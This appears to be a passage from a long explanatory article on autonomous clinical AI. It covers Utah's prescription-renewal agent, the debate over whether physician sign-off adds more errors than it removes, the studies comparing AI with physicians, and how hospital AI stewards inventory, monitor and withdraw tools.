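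Utah is also considering other ways for an agent to earn authority. One would resemble a doctor's career, with training that federal regulators evaluate, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. Others would rely on clinical trials, work under a physician's supervision, or monitoring throughout a system's life. The residency analogy is appealing but shouldn't replace counting an agent's errors. A resident who learns to treat one patient has usually learned something that carries over to the next, but it is riskier to assume this of software, which can handle 100 cases well and fail on one that looks almost identical.

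### When no clinician is free to step in

Doctronic's main argument for its agent is that Utah has too few doctors. According to the company's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. An agent could help most in these areas, but they also have the fewest people to notice its mistakes or take over a difficult case. That is a strong reason to guarantee human override for these areas, meaning that a clinician is available and has the power to stop or replace the agent's decision.

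Utah's agreement allows patients to ask for a physician at any point. When the AI declined to recommend a renewal, patients got a telehealth appointment, according to the state's data sheet as quoted by Human Progress. This safeguard doesn't depend on a doctor living nearby. But earlier in the process, if the AI cannot identify the patient or read the prescription from the photograph, the protocol offers only an email address for technical support. A patient with a worn label and two tablets left needs a clinician or pharmacist more than a technician.

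Escalations also take more clinical time than readers might expect from a system called "autonomous." At Utah's rates, 280 of every 1,000 requests go to a physician, which would take 70 hours at 15 minutes per appointment. Signing off the other 720 at three minutes each would take 36 hours. If those times are roughly right, ending sign-off would save only about a third of the physicians' work, and a district without enough doctors would still have to find 70 hours for the appointments.

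A clinic could therefore make the agent's authority depend on staffing. The agent's scope might name the clinician on duty, set a maximum waiting time, and stop the agent from taking new requests when the wait exceeds that limit. The scope also needs a safe default for patients who are already waiting. For many drugs in Utah, that could be the emergency refill that pharmacists are already allowed to give, which would leave up to about a month for someone to review the case properly. The pharmacist could check the patient's blood pressure at the same visit.

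Requiring a human override could keep agents out of places where patients would otherwise get no care. This is seldom a problem for prescription renewals, since a remote physician or a local pharmacist can often provide the override. It would be a greater concern for a remote clinic with no pharmacist and a poor connection. Even there, the clinic could let the agent renew low-risk drugs and keep drugs such as blood thinners for days when it can reach a clinician.

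## The case for removing the human reviewer

Letting a clinician overrule an AI makes sense only if the clinician's changes do more good than harm. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla doubt that this will remain true for long. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the American Medical Association's journal JAMA, they predict that AI working alone will give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI.

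### The argument and its authors

The prediction rests on four steps:

1. AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant facts from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
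3. The gap will widen, because AI is improving fast and physicians who rely on it may lose their skills.
4. Requiring a person to correct the AI's errors will therefore make care worse.

The case for removing the human reviewer excludes surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy because they are done by hand. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), proponents expect AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, but admit that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. They want to remove clinician sign-off, but hospitals would still have to test a tool before launch. If anything, the testing would have to be better, since no clinician would be there to catch what it missed.

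Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, spent years dismissing Vinod Khosla's forecasts about AI doctors. When he decided to examine the idea seriously, he brought in Khosla, who suggested adding his son Neal, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai, so both men stand to gain if regulators let AI work without physicians. The physician Vinay Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The Khoslas' financial interest is a good reason to look closely at the studies behind their argument, though it doesn't make the argument false.

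At the end of September 2026, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). In the same week, the consultancy McKinsey claimed that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. Both claims are about what AI can do, not whether a human reviewer makes its performance worse.

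### How review can add errors

Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the better an AI gets, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. A short formula makes this exact. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the false-overturn rate, as a share of the correct outputs. If reviewers correct every error they catch:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

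Here e(1 − c) is the share of outputs with AI errors that the reviewers miss, and (1 − e)f is the share that were correct until the reviewers spoiled them. Suppose the catch rate, *c*, is 60% and *f* is 5%. Both figures are invented, and the catch rate is higher than most planted-error experiments have found.

| AI's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | AI errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors per 1,000 after review |
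|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 47 or 48 | 67 or 68 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 1 | Fewer than 1 | 50 | About 50 |

Human review cuts a 10% error rate to 8.5% but raises a 2% rate to 5.7%. The reviewers are equally good in every row, but when the AI makes fewer errors, there are more correct outputs that they could wrongly change.

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers remove more than they add, which means that ec > (1 − e)f. Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

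e > f ÷ (c + f)

With the figures above, the break-even error rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or 7.7%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, review adds more errors than it corrects.

| Catch rate | Break-even AI error rate if reviewers spoil 5% of correct outputs | If they spoil 1% | If they spoil 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.3% | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| 60% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |

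Hospitals that train reviewers only to find mistakes neglect the false-overturn rate, which matters more than the catch rate. Raising the catch rate from 30% to 90% lowers the break-even point by less than two thirds, while cutting false overturns from 5% to 1% lowers it by nearly four fifths.

Some evidence suggests that false overturns are common. In the mammogram experiment with planted errors, radiologists gave the right rating only about 80% of the time when the supposed AI had suggested it, so *f* was about 20%. The very experienced radiologists caught 46% of the wrong suggestions, which puts their break-even point at about 30%. The break-even point for the inexperienced radiologists was 50%. Good radiologists differ on such fine distinctions between ratings, so many of the "errors" would have changed nothing for the patient. But in Google's test of physician sign-off on its chatbot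 AMIE, the reviewers' edits also did more harm than good, improving the diagnosis in four scenarios and worsening it in 13.

Under the formula, a reviewer who accepts everything leaves the error rate unchanged, because the catch rate and the false-overturn rate are both zero. Automation bias therefore makes review useless but not harmful. Reviewers do harm only when they overrule an AI that is right. The JAMA article argues that they will, citing research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. About 75% of studies on the subject found it, according to Medical Economics, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

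Reviewers can show both tendencies, on different tools or on different days. They probably also adapt. A physician who has seen an AI get 999 cases right in a row is unlikely to keep changing one answer in 20, so the bottom row of the first table is a worst case. A hospital can't tell which side of the break-even point it is on without measuring *f*, and planting errors measures only *c*.

### When some errors matter more

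Counting errors treats every error as equally bad. In the invented clinic, ten of the 865 renewals that the agent proposes are wrong, and a physician with a 30% catch rate stops three of them. By a simple count, the physician is worth having only if they wrongly stop fewer than three of the 855 good renewals. Most clinics would accept more wrongly stopped renewals than that, because a patient whose hay-fever tablets arrive two days late loses very little, while the woman on lisinopril could die.

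To include harm, multiply each side of the condition by the average harm involved:

e × c × (harm of a caught error) > (1 − e) × f × (harm of a false overturn)

At a 2% error rate, the reviewers in the first table correct 12 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 49. Review therefore reduces total harm if the errors they correct are more than about four times as harmful as the ones they introduce. If they are ten times as harmful, the 20 errors made without review count for ten points each, or 200 points of harm. With review, eight of those errors remain and the 49 new ones add one point each, so the total harm falls by about a third, to 129 points, even though the number of errors almost triples.

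Weighting errors by harm can also count against the reviewer. The condition uses the harm of the errors that reviewers *catch*, which is small if they fix spelling but miss omitted drugs. A false overturn can also do serious harm, as when a physician withholds a blood thinner from a patient who needs it.

A hospital can reduce the harm from false overturns by letting a reviewer hold an output and ask for more information, but requiring a second opinion to replace it. Most false overturns would then cause only a delay. In the example with a 2% error rate, 61 of 1,000 cases would need a second opinion. If the second physician judged 80% of those correctly, the total would return to about 20 errors, the same as with no review. The extra work is therefore worthwhile only where the errors that review catches are much more dangerous than those it introduces.

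### Does AI beat physicians at the five tasks?

AI usually diagnoses written cases more accurately than physicians do. Medical Economics lists several of the studies that the JAMA article relies on. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, at a 19.1% lower cost per case. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as doctors do when a patient puzzles them.

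*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, preprint 2024, published in *Science* in 2026) is the most careful comparison. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview model on several sets of written cases. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 86%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary reference tools. The study also gave the related o1 model and two internists notes from three stages of care for 79 real patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency department. Other physicians, who couldn't tell human answers from AI ones, judged whether each list of diagnoses contained the right answer or something very close.

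| Stage | o1 | Internist 1 | Internist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment in the emergency department | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that the published version covers 76 patients and has similar figures at triage (67% against 55% and 50%).

This supports the first step of the argument, and current AI is probably better still, because OpenAI released both models in 2024. But o1's lead over the better internist shrank from nine patients at triage to three at admission, when the notes were fuller and included the treating doctors' own assessments. On a separate set of training cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which would count most in a harm-weighted total. Brodeur and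 colleagues call the emergency test a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors focus more on urgency and immediate treatment than on naming the disease.

### Who gathered the facts

Written cases weaken the whole argument because somebody has already talked to the patient, decided what matters, and recorded it fully and correctly. A reader's comment below Prasad's post points out that this leaves a reviewing physician with nothing to correct. In a clinic, much of a reviewer's job is finding out what is true. A vignette could include the spironolactone that the woman on lisinopril forgot to mention only if its writer wanted to test for that.

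The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers planted one false detail in the clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of outputs. Real records also contain many accidental errors.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, raised a similar objection. He agrees that AI often beats doctors when it starts from a curated set of facts, and that doctors sometimes get in the way, but he argues that patients usually don't know which facts are important. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case to it than when it received the written case directly.

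*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the Oxford participants were relaying somebody else's illness. A participant who read "the worst headache of my life" might type "a bad headache", but a real sufferer would not. They prefer a study of AMIE in which physicians judged its questioning far better than that of human doctors. For example, the physicians rated 97% of AMIE's conversations favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint, compared with 50% of the doctors'.

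Their criticism of the Oxford study is fair, but it also applies to AMIE. The patients in the AMIE study were actors, so they too were describing someone else's illness, and they had presumably learned their parts better than most patients know their own histories. The evidence that AI can do the first of the five tasks, getting the facts, is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can diagnose.

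### Does AI alone beat the pair?

This debate started with the result of a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through six written cases, half with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76%, barely more than the 74% of those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that such results contradict the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, which holds that a person with a computer will outperform either alone.

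The physicians in the trial could ask GPT-4 for help, but they did not approve or reject its finished answer, so the trial did not test sign-off. Many participants in such studies had also never used a system like it. The scoring gave points for listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so a physician who knew the answer but wrote little could lose marks. On the five cases about what to do next, physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, with a median of 41% compared with 42%.

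*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* for people and AI together |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
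| Against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The last row is the main support for the claim that AI alone does better than a person and AI together. One team's experiments with three tasks show the same pattern. AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. AI was also right 73% of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

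This pattern is strong, but it is a poor guide to any one hospital tool. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and many of the participants were students or online workers. Results varied enormously between experiments, and about 85% of them concerned a choice among fixed options. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the two together did significantly better at creating something, such as a text, than at making choices, so the losses may not carry over to a physician who edits a discharge summary. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, also cited in the JAMA paper, found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, which is a reason to save the physicians' time but not evidence that they do harm.

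The JAMA article's comparison with chess also weakens its case. According to the article, an unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, but AI alone did not overtake the best teams of people and computers until 2017. If so, the teams stayed ahead for about 12 years after computers became better than people. AI could likewise outperform physicians long before it outperforms physicians working with AI. Chess is also easier for a machine because both players can see the whole board.

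### What happened with real patients

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence from live care is a study by Zeltzer of 461 visits. An AI system questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Physicians then saw the same patients, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made their own. Judges rated the AI's recommendations higher than the physicians'. The study answers part of the objection about curated facts, because the AI collected the facts itself.

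The study covers only a small part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study of virtual urgent care that appears to be this one. The patients had simple complaints, mainly respiratory and urinary, and in 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. It left these harder cases to a person, so the study supports selective review more strongly than removing the reviewer altogether.

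In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. Most of this large benefit may come from the AI being available every day when a physician isn't. The trial compared the AI with a physician working without it, so it cannot show whether having a physician check the AI's doses would have improved or worsened the results.

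*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* explains why results like Zeltzer's may not mean healthier patients. Healthcare quality researchers distinguish processes, such as ordering the right test, from outcomes, such as recovering. Over decades of trying to improve care, they learned that better processes often fail to produce better outcomes. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which records improved but treatment failures did not fall. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, and it tested clinicians with AI, which the JAMA paper predicts will do worse than AI alone. Ranji's main point still holds despite these limits, because nearly all the evidence that AI alone is better measures processes.

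| Study | Cases | AI alone | People alone | Together | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial, 2024 | 6 written | 92% | 74% | 76% | Points for diagnostic reasoning |
| Brodeur and colleagues, triage | 79 real records | 66% | 48% and 54% | Not tested | Right or very close diagnosis |
| Zeltzer | 461 real visits | Better | Not tested | Worse | Judges' rating of treatment |
| Insulin trial, 2023 | Real patients | 15 days | More than 56 days | Not tested | Time to the right dose |
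| Kenyan trial | 9,691 real patients | Not tested | 2.0% | 2.2% | Treatment failure |
| Swedish breast screening (MASAI) | 105,934 real women | Not tested | 1.76 per 1,000 | 1.55 per 1,000 | Cancers found between screening rounds |

No study in the table compares patient outcomes under all three arrangements. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) considers the reading of medical images AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far and says that randomised trials have validated it. In MASAI, though, a radiologist still read every scan. The lack of evidence also weakens the case for sign-off, since none of these trials shows that a physician's signature on an AI's decision improves outcomes.

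### Will the gap widen?

AI is improving quickly, as argued in JAMA. GPT-4 gave the right or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% of 70 published case puzzles, and o1-preview did so in 88.6%. Critics who attack the present evidence therefore miss part of the argument. According to TecnoAndroid, Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast concerns the next four years.

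The other half of the claim, that physicians will get worse, is less certain, because studies of endoscopists have had conflicting results on whether using AI erodes their skill. AI that makes fewer mistakes on average may also still make more in some kinds of cases. A few studies since 2024 found that physicians still matched or outperformed AI, including at diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation and at cases with unusual features. If AI's remaining errors are concentrated in such cases, a physician who reviews only those could remain useful long after reviewing every case does more harm than good.

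### Judgment and accountability

The American Medical Association rejects the conclusion. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, says in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026). Whyte also objects that many of the cited studies were unblinded simulations and that some do not support the thesis.

The AMA's better argument, made in an August 2026 framework written with the Digital Medicine Society, is that physicians balance competing risks and make decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. For example, the guideline may favour a blood thinner for an 88-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who keeps falling, and the AI recommends one. Her physician knows that she fears a bleed more than a stroke, and does not prescribe it. A grader who checks treatment against guidelines will record a false overturn. So *f* partly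 measures disagreement about the right answer, and a study that scores "guideline-concordant treatment" will make physicians who listen to their patients look careless.

That doesn't excuse most departures from guidelines. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite studies in which 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions were taking drugs from a standard list of those considered inappropriate for their age. Few of those prescriptions can have come from a thoughtful conversation about the patient's goals. An AI can also ask about preferences, though it is unknown whether patients will answer it as frankly.

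Accountability is a separate argument for keeping a reviewer, because somebody has to explain the decision and answer for it if an AI acts alone and a patient dies. epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules are still designed for care supervised by a human, and that no payment category exists for care without a clinician. These are practical obstacles to removing reviewers, but they don't show that review makes patients safer, and a physician who signs 300 decisions an hour can't really answer for any of them. A hospital could instead hold a named person responsible for the tool's overall performance, which is a large part of an AI steward's job.

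Wachter defends physicians by comparing them to doormen. People expected automatic doors to eliminate doormen, but they also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths. The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. A physician can break bad news, examine a swollen leg and help a patient choose between treatments without having to approve every diagnosis the AI makes. The analogy gives a good reason to keep physicians, but it does little to justify requiring their approval of the AI's diagnoses.

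### Who is more accurate, and on which cases

A position between the two camps is that the right arrangement depends on the task. Given Vaccaro and colleagues' results, the first thing to check is whether the physician or the AI is more accurate, but it matters just as much whether they make different errors.

Suppose that an AI answers a yes-or-no question, and a reviewing physician sometimes overrules it when they disagree. The physician can correct an error only in cases where the AI alone is wrong, and can introduce one only in cases where the physician alone is wrong. If there are 3.5 times as many cases of the second kind as of the first, the physician must be at least 3.5 times as likely to overrule the AI in a disagreement where it is wrong as in one where it is right, to avoid introducing more errors than they correct.

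| Physician's own errors | Errors both make | Only the AI wrong | Only the physician wrong | Discrimination needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 40 | 15 | About 0.4 |
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 150 | 10 | 40 | 140 | 3.5 |
| 150 | 40 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

A physician who makes only 25 errors improves the result even by overruling the AI every time they disagree. One who makes 150 can still help if those errors are mostly different from the AI's and the physician has some sense of when the AI is wrong. If the two mostly fail on the same cases, the physician would have to judge the AI almost perfectly to help, and the JAMA paper's claim that review will probably do harm is correct.

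A hospital has some control over which of the last two rows describes it, because a physician who reads only the AI's summary will share more of the AI's errors than one who opens the patient's record. The case for removing the reviewer is strongest when the hospital has taken away the reviewer's access to independent information or the time to use it.

The numbers needed for such a table are fairly easy to collect. A silent trial gives the hospital two independent answers for every case, so it can count the cases each got wrong. The hospital can also test the effect of sign-off while still having every output reviewed. Independent physicians compare the AI's original and the signed version against the full record, without knowing which is which.

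Proving an effect on patients is much harder. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.7%. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is what holds back tests in real care. But the central claim in the dispute, that reviewers add more errors than they remove, can be tested without such a trial. If sign-off raised an error rate from 2% to 5.7%, a test with about 350 records would have an 80% chance of showing it. At 15 minutes each, the records would take under 90 hours of physicians' time, and the invented clinic produces enough renewals for the test in two weeks.

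## What an AI steward does

A hospital needs someone to run the tests that justify keeping or removing its reviewers, and to notice when the results no longer hold. A physician at the invented clinic who stops a bad renewal protects that patient, but the agent will keep making the same mistake unless someone collects such errors, finds the cause and gets it fixed.

### The comparison with antibiotics

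In *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) proposed that health systems create stewardship programmes for algorithms, similar to the committees that oversee antibiotic use. The programmes would make sure that hospitals use AI safely, effectively and fairly, and that it benefits patients of every kind. *Algor-ethics*, a later article on AI in intensive care, extends the idea to the whole life of a system, from training to evaluation in use.

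Infection specialists and pharmacists usually run antibiotic stewardship. Hospitals need it because overuse breeds resistant bacteria, so a prescription that suits one patient can harm others whom the prescriber never meets. A faulty algorithm poses a similar problem because its errors affect many patients under many doctors. An antibiotic team can restrict drugs, approve them in advance, audit prescriptions and advise at the bedside, but not all of these powers apply to software.

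Restriction, as used in antibiotic stewardship, also works well for AI. A steward can limit a tool to certain users or switch it off across a hospital in minutes. But stewards can restrict only the tools they know about. An antibiotic reaches a ward only if the pharmacy stocks it, whereas AI can arrive unnoticed inside software that the hospital already owns. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of the Chicago health system Rush, told a conference panel that DocuSign, which handles his contracts, started summarising them after an upgrade without any prior discussion, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

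When a surgeon asks for a restricted antibiotic, the antibiotic stewardship team decides whether that one patient should have it. An AI steward instead approves a tool for thousands of patients, based on testing before launch. So if a hospital's managers announce that stewards "approve all AI", patients still don't know whether anyone checks the outputs in their own care.

Auditing with feedback should work for both antibiotics and AI. An antibiotic pharmacist reads recent prescriptions and tells the prescribers what to change. An AI steward can likewise review AI outputs that clinicians have signed and give them feedback. Penda, a Kenyan clinic network, did something close to this when it showed clinicians how often they left the AI's warnings unresolved.

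Of an infection specialist's powers, giving bedside advice is the hardest for an AI steward to copy. The specialist knows more about infections than the surgeon who asks for help, but an AI steward seldom knows more about sepsis than the ward staff. The steward's expertise is in how the tool fails, which is more useful for training staff than for arguing about one patient.

### Who holds the job

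"AI steward" has no fixed meaning. Hospitals divide the work among people with various titles, and a steward may have the power to withdraw a tool at one hospital but only file reports at another. Outside rules do little to define the role. According to *Mapping AI regulation in health care*, an index of policies as of January 2026, more than 100 bodies have issued policies on health AI, and advisory documents outnumber binding clinical rules.

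| Post | Main work | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief health AI officer | Oversees policy and the whole collection of tools | May also be responsible for getting staff to use AI |
| Clinical safety officer (England) | Leads the assessment of hazards in health software | May see little of the tool's daily performance |
| Model owner or model steward | Watches the software's performance and handles updates | May not recognise a clinical error |
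| Clinical owner or departmental lead | Decides how the tool fits the ward's work | Often wanted the tool in the first place |
| Ethics or compliance lead | Reviews fairness, privacy and contracts | Often has no role after launch |
| Person assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Supervises one system in use | May have no time set aside for it |

Nabile Safdar, a radiologist, is the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. His team designs the health system's governance, manages its AI projects and evaluates how they perform, according to Becker's Hospital Review. England's clinical safety officers have a narrower job. NHS standards require both the company that makes health software and the organisation that deploys it to have one, who must be a registered clinician who knows risk management. *The EU AI Act*, the compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes an arrangement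 in which a facility designates qualified people for each high-risk system and gives them the authority and technical means to change or deactivate it.

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend at least two owners for every tool, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the software. A hospital needs its own technical owner even for a product it has bought, and some hospitals appoint someone from the IT department. A separate governance team supervises the owners and preferably includes none of them. This separation is sensible because people who have spent a year introducing a tool are poor judges of whether to withdraw it.

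Oversight of clinical AI can easily involve too many senior people. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the American Medical Association's three-tier model of executives, advisory councils and clinical specialties. The executive tier often includes eight officers, from the chief medical officer to the general counsel. All eight may have useful input on a sepsis alert, but a nurse who thinks the alert has stopped working needs one named person to call.

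The American Medical Association's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) also takes a broader view of stewardship. It lists stewarding technology among five enduring responsibilities of physicians and doesn't ask hospitals to appoint anyone to do it. Under the framework, physicians should help decide where human oversight remains essential, contribute to continuous evaluation, and step in when technology fails an individual patient.

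Every physician probably has this duty, but it can't replace an appointed steward. Suppose five physicians share the invented clinic's renewals and catch three of the ten bad ones in a month. Most of them will see one error or none, and each error will look like an isolated slip. Only someone who sees all three can notice that the agent keeps missing drugs started in hospital. The steward will have very little information, though, unless physicians report the errors they catch. Older AMA policy seems to reflect the need for a steward, since it calls for "new professional roles" to guide health AI.

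Matthew Gold, a physician, has proposed another way to pool what doctors see. In *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, a draft resolution for the AMA's section for hospital medical staffs, Gold (2026) asks physicians to meet as often as weekly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. At one minute per case, the invented clinic's 865 renewals would take more than 14 hours of meetings a month. Reviewing only the reported errors and a random sample would be more realistic.

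### One sepsis alert, from purchase to retirement

The steward's work is easiest to follow through a single tool. Suppose the hypothetical hospital with 5,000 admissions a year and about 30 sepsis cases a month buys a sepsis alert.

The steward starts by entering the alert in an inventory, a searchable list of every AI tool in the organisation. The entry gives the tool's purpose, its intended users, the conditions for using it and the people accountable for it. For this alert, it should also record the software version and the local threshold. The supplier may not volunteer the technical details. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that a federal proposal of December 2025 would end the requirement for certified record software to include "model cards", which describe how an AI model works. The steward may therefore have to write a requirement for this information into the contract.

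Large health systems have outgrown spreadsheets for tracking their AI tools, though a spreadsheet may be enough for a single alert. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month, according to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*. At that rate, the number would double in about six months. Inova used to list the features in spreadsheets and keep suppliers' answers in Word documents, but has since moved to a commercial platform.

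The steward then assigns a risk tier based on how likely an error is and how badly it could hurt someone. The sepsis alert belongs in a high tier because a missed case can kill the patient, and a nurse who sees no alert has no output to question.

Ethics and compliance review comes next. Atlantic Health System, in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, separates the two, according to the American Medical Association's *As they push ahead with AI, health leaders must set rules* (2025). One review covers privacy and legal matters, and another team, which includes physicians, statisticians and ethicists, examines how the tool will affect patients. For the sepsis alert, a compliance reviewer would ask where the patients' data goes and whether the supplier may train on it. An ethicist might ask which patients the nurses should see first when alerts outnumber nurses, or whether the model underestimates risk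 in some groups. Joyce and colleagues treat such bias as a safety problem because a group that gets fewer alerts also gets treated later.

Someone other than the person who wants the tool should answer these questions. At Inova, leaders used to complete the ethics assessments for projects they sponsored. Bryan Health System uses five groups, covering clinical care, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analysis. Each group has its own 12 questions, and a central workgroup decides which tools need all 60. Patients rarely take part. Parker, Economou and Silcox found in *AI Governance in Health Systems* that many health systems wanted to include patients, but had trouble giving outsiders access to the full review and finding patients with the right background.

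If the local tests went well, the hospital approves the alert. The approval should state in advance what would make the hospital suspend the alert and what staff will do instead. Joyce and colleagues recommend this kind of backup plan so that switching off a tool doesn't disrupt care. The plan matters more after a year or two, when newer nurses may never have worked without the alert.

Training should cover what the tool misses. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so a nurse must not take the absence of an alert during that hour as reassurance. For high-risk tools, a hospital could require staff to pass a test before they get access, as it does for some procedures.

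### Watching for drift

After launch, the steward watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, data or working habits change. In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) call this danger silent failure, because the system appears to work normally while it becomes less useful. Incident reports are badly suited to finding drift because each report needs an event, and a slow decline may not produce one that anybody recognises.

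Gautney told the American Medical Association that AI systems can detect when they have drifted badly, but that the people running them have to spot the start of a drift. He wants both automated monitoring and alert front-line staff. Both are necessary because a nurse can notice a strange alert but can't tell that the tool is catching fewer cases than it did a few months earlier.

Even good monitoring takes time to detect a decline. Suppose a sepsis alert normally catches 60% of a hospital's 30 monthly cases, or 18, and the steward investigates any month in which it catches 12 or fewer. Chance alone would trigger a false investigation about once every four years, which is tolerable. If the true rate fell to 45%, this rule would have only a 36% chance of triggering an investigation in any one month, and about a one in four chance of missing the decline for three months in a row. By then the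 alert would have missed 13 or 14 more patients than it would have at its normal rate.

The steward can get an earlier warning by counting flagged patients. If 13% of flagged patients have sepsis, as at Michigan, the hospital should see about 138 flags a month. If a broken laboratory feed cut that to about 104, the steward could notice within weeks, without waiting for anyone to establish who had sepsis. A change in the count is a good reason to check the tool, though it doesn't prove that the tool is worse, since there may be fewer sick patients. Yang and colleagues also want results for separate patient groups, because a stable average can hide a decline in one group. At this hospital the groups would be so small that the steward would need a year or more of data, or partners to share data with.

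A tool that writes notes has no such count to watch, so the steward has to keep pulling random notes and comparing them with recordings or charts. This takes clinicians' time every month, and a busy hospital could easily stop doing it.

### Incidents, changes and withdrawal

Patients and families often notice ordinary medical mistakes, but they can't report an AI error if they don't know anyone used AI. Staff may not know either. Duke Health in North Carolina therefore added an AI flag to its existing safety incident form. When a reporter ticks it, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical and model owners. They record the cause, the severity and the potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. Joyce and colleagues, one of whom works on the Duke programme, say serious cases go to governance leaders. Complaints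 that aren't about safety, such as a confusing screen, go into a separate log.

Near misses deserve as much attention as injuries. In the invented clinic, a physician who spots the missing spironolactone at sign-off will probably correct the file and move on. If the physician also reports the omission, the steward learns of the fault before it hurts anyone. But reporting has to take only seconds, and Joyce and colleagues suggest something as simple as a thumbs-down button.

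An update to the tool can restart the whole process because it may replace the model the hospital tested. Joyce and colleagues say hospitals should require suppliers to point out version changes that may affect safety. The steward then decides whether the update is small enough to need only a rerun of the old test cases or large enough to need a new silent trial. Staff changes also matter, because if the clinical owner leaves and nobody takes over, the inventory will still list someone who can no longer be reached.

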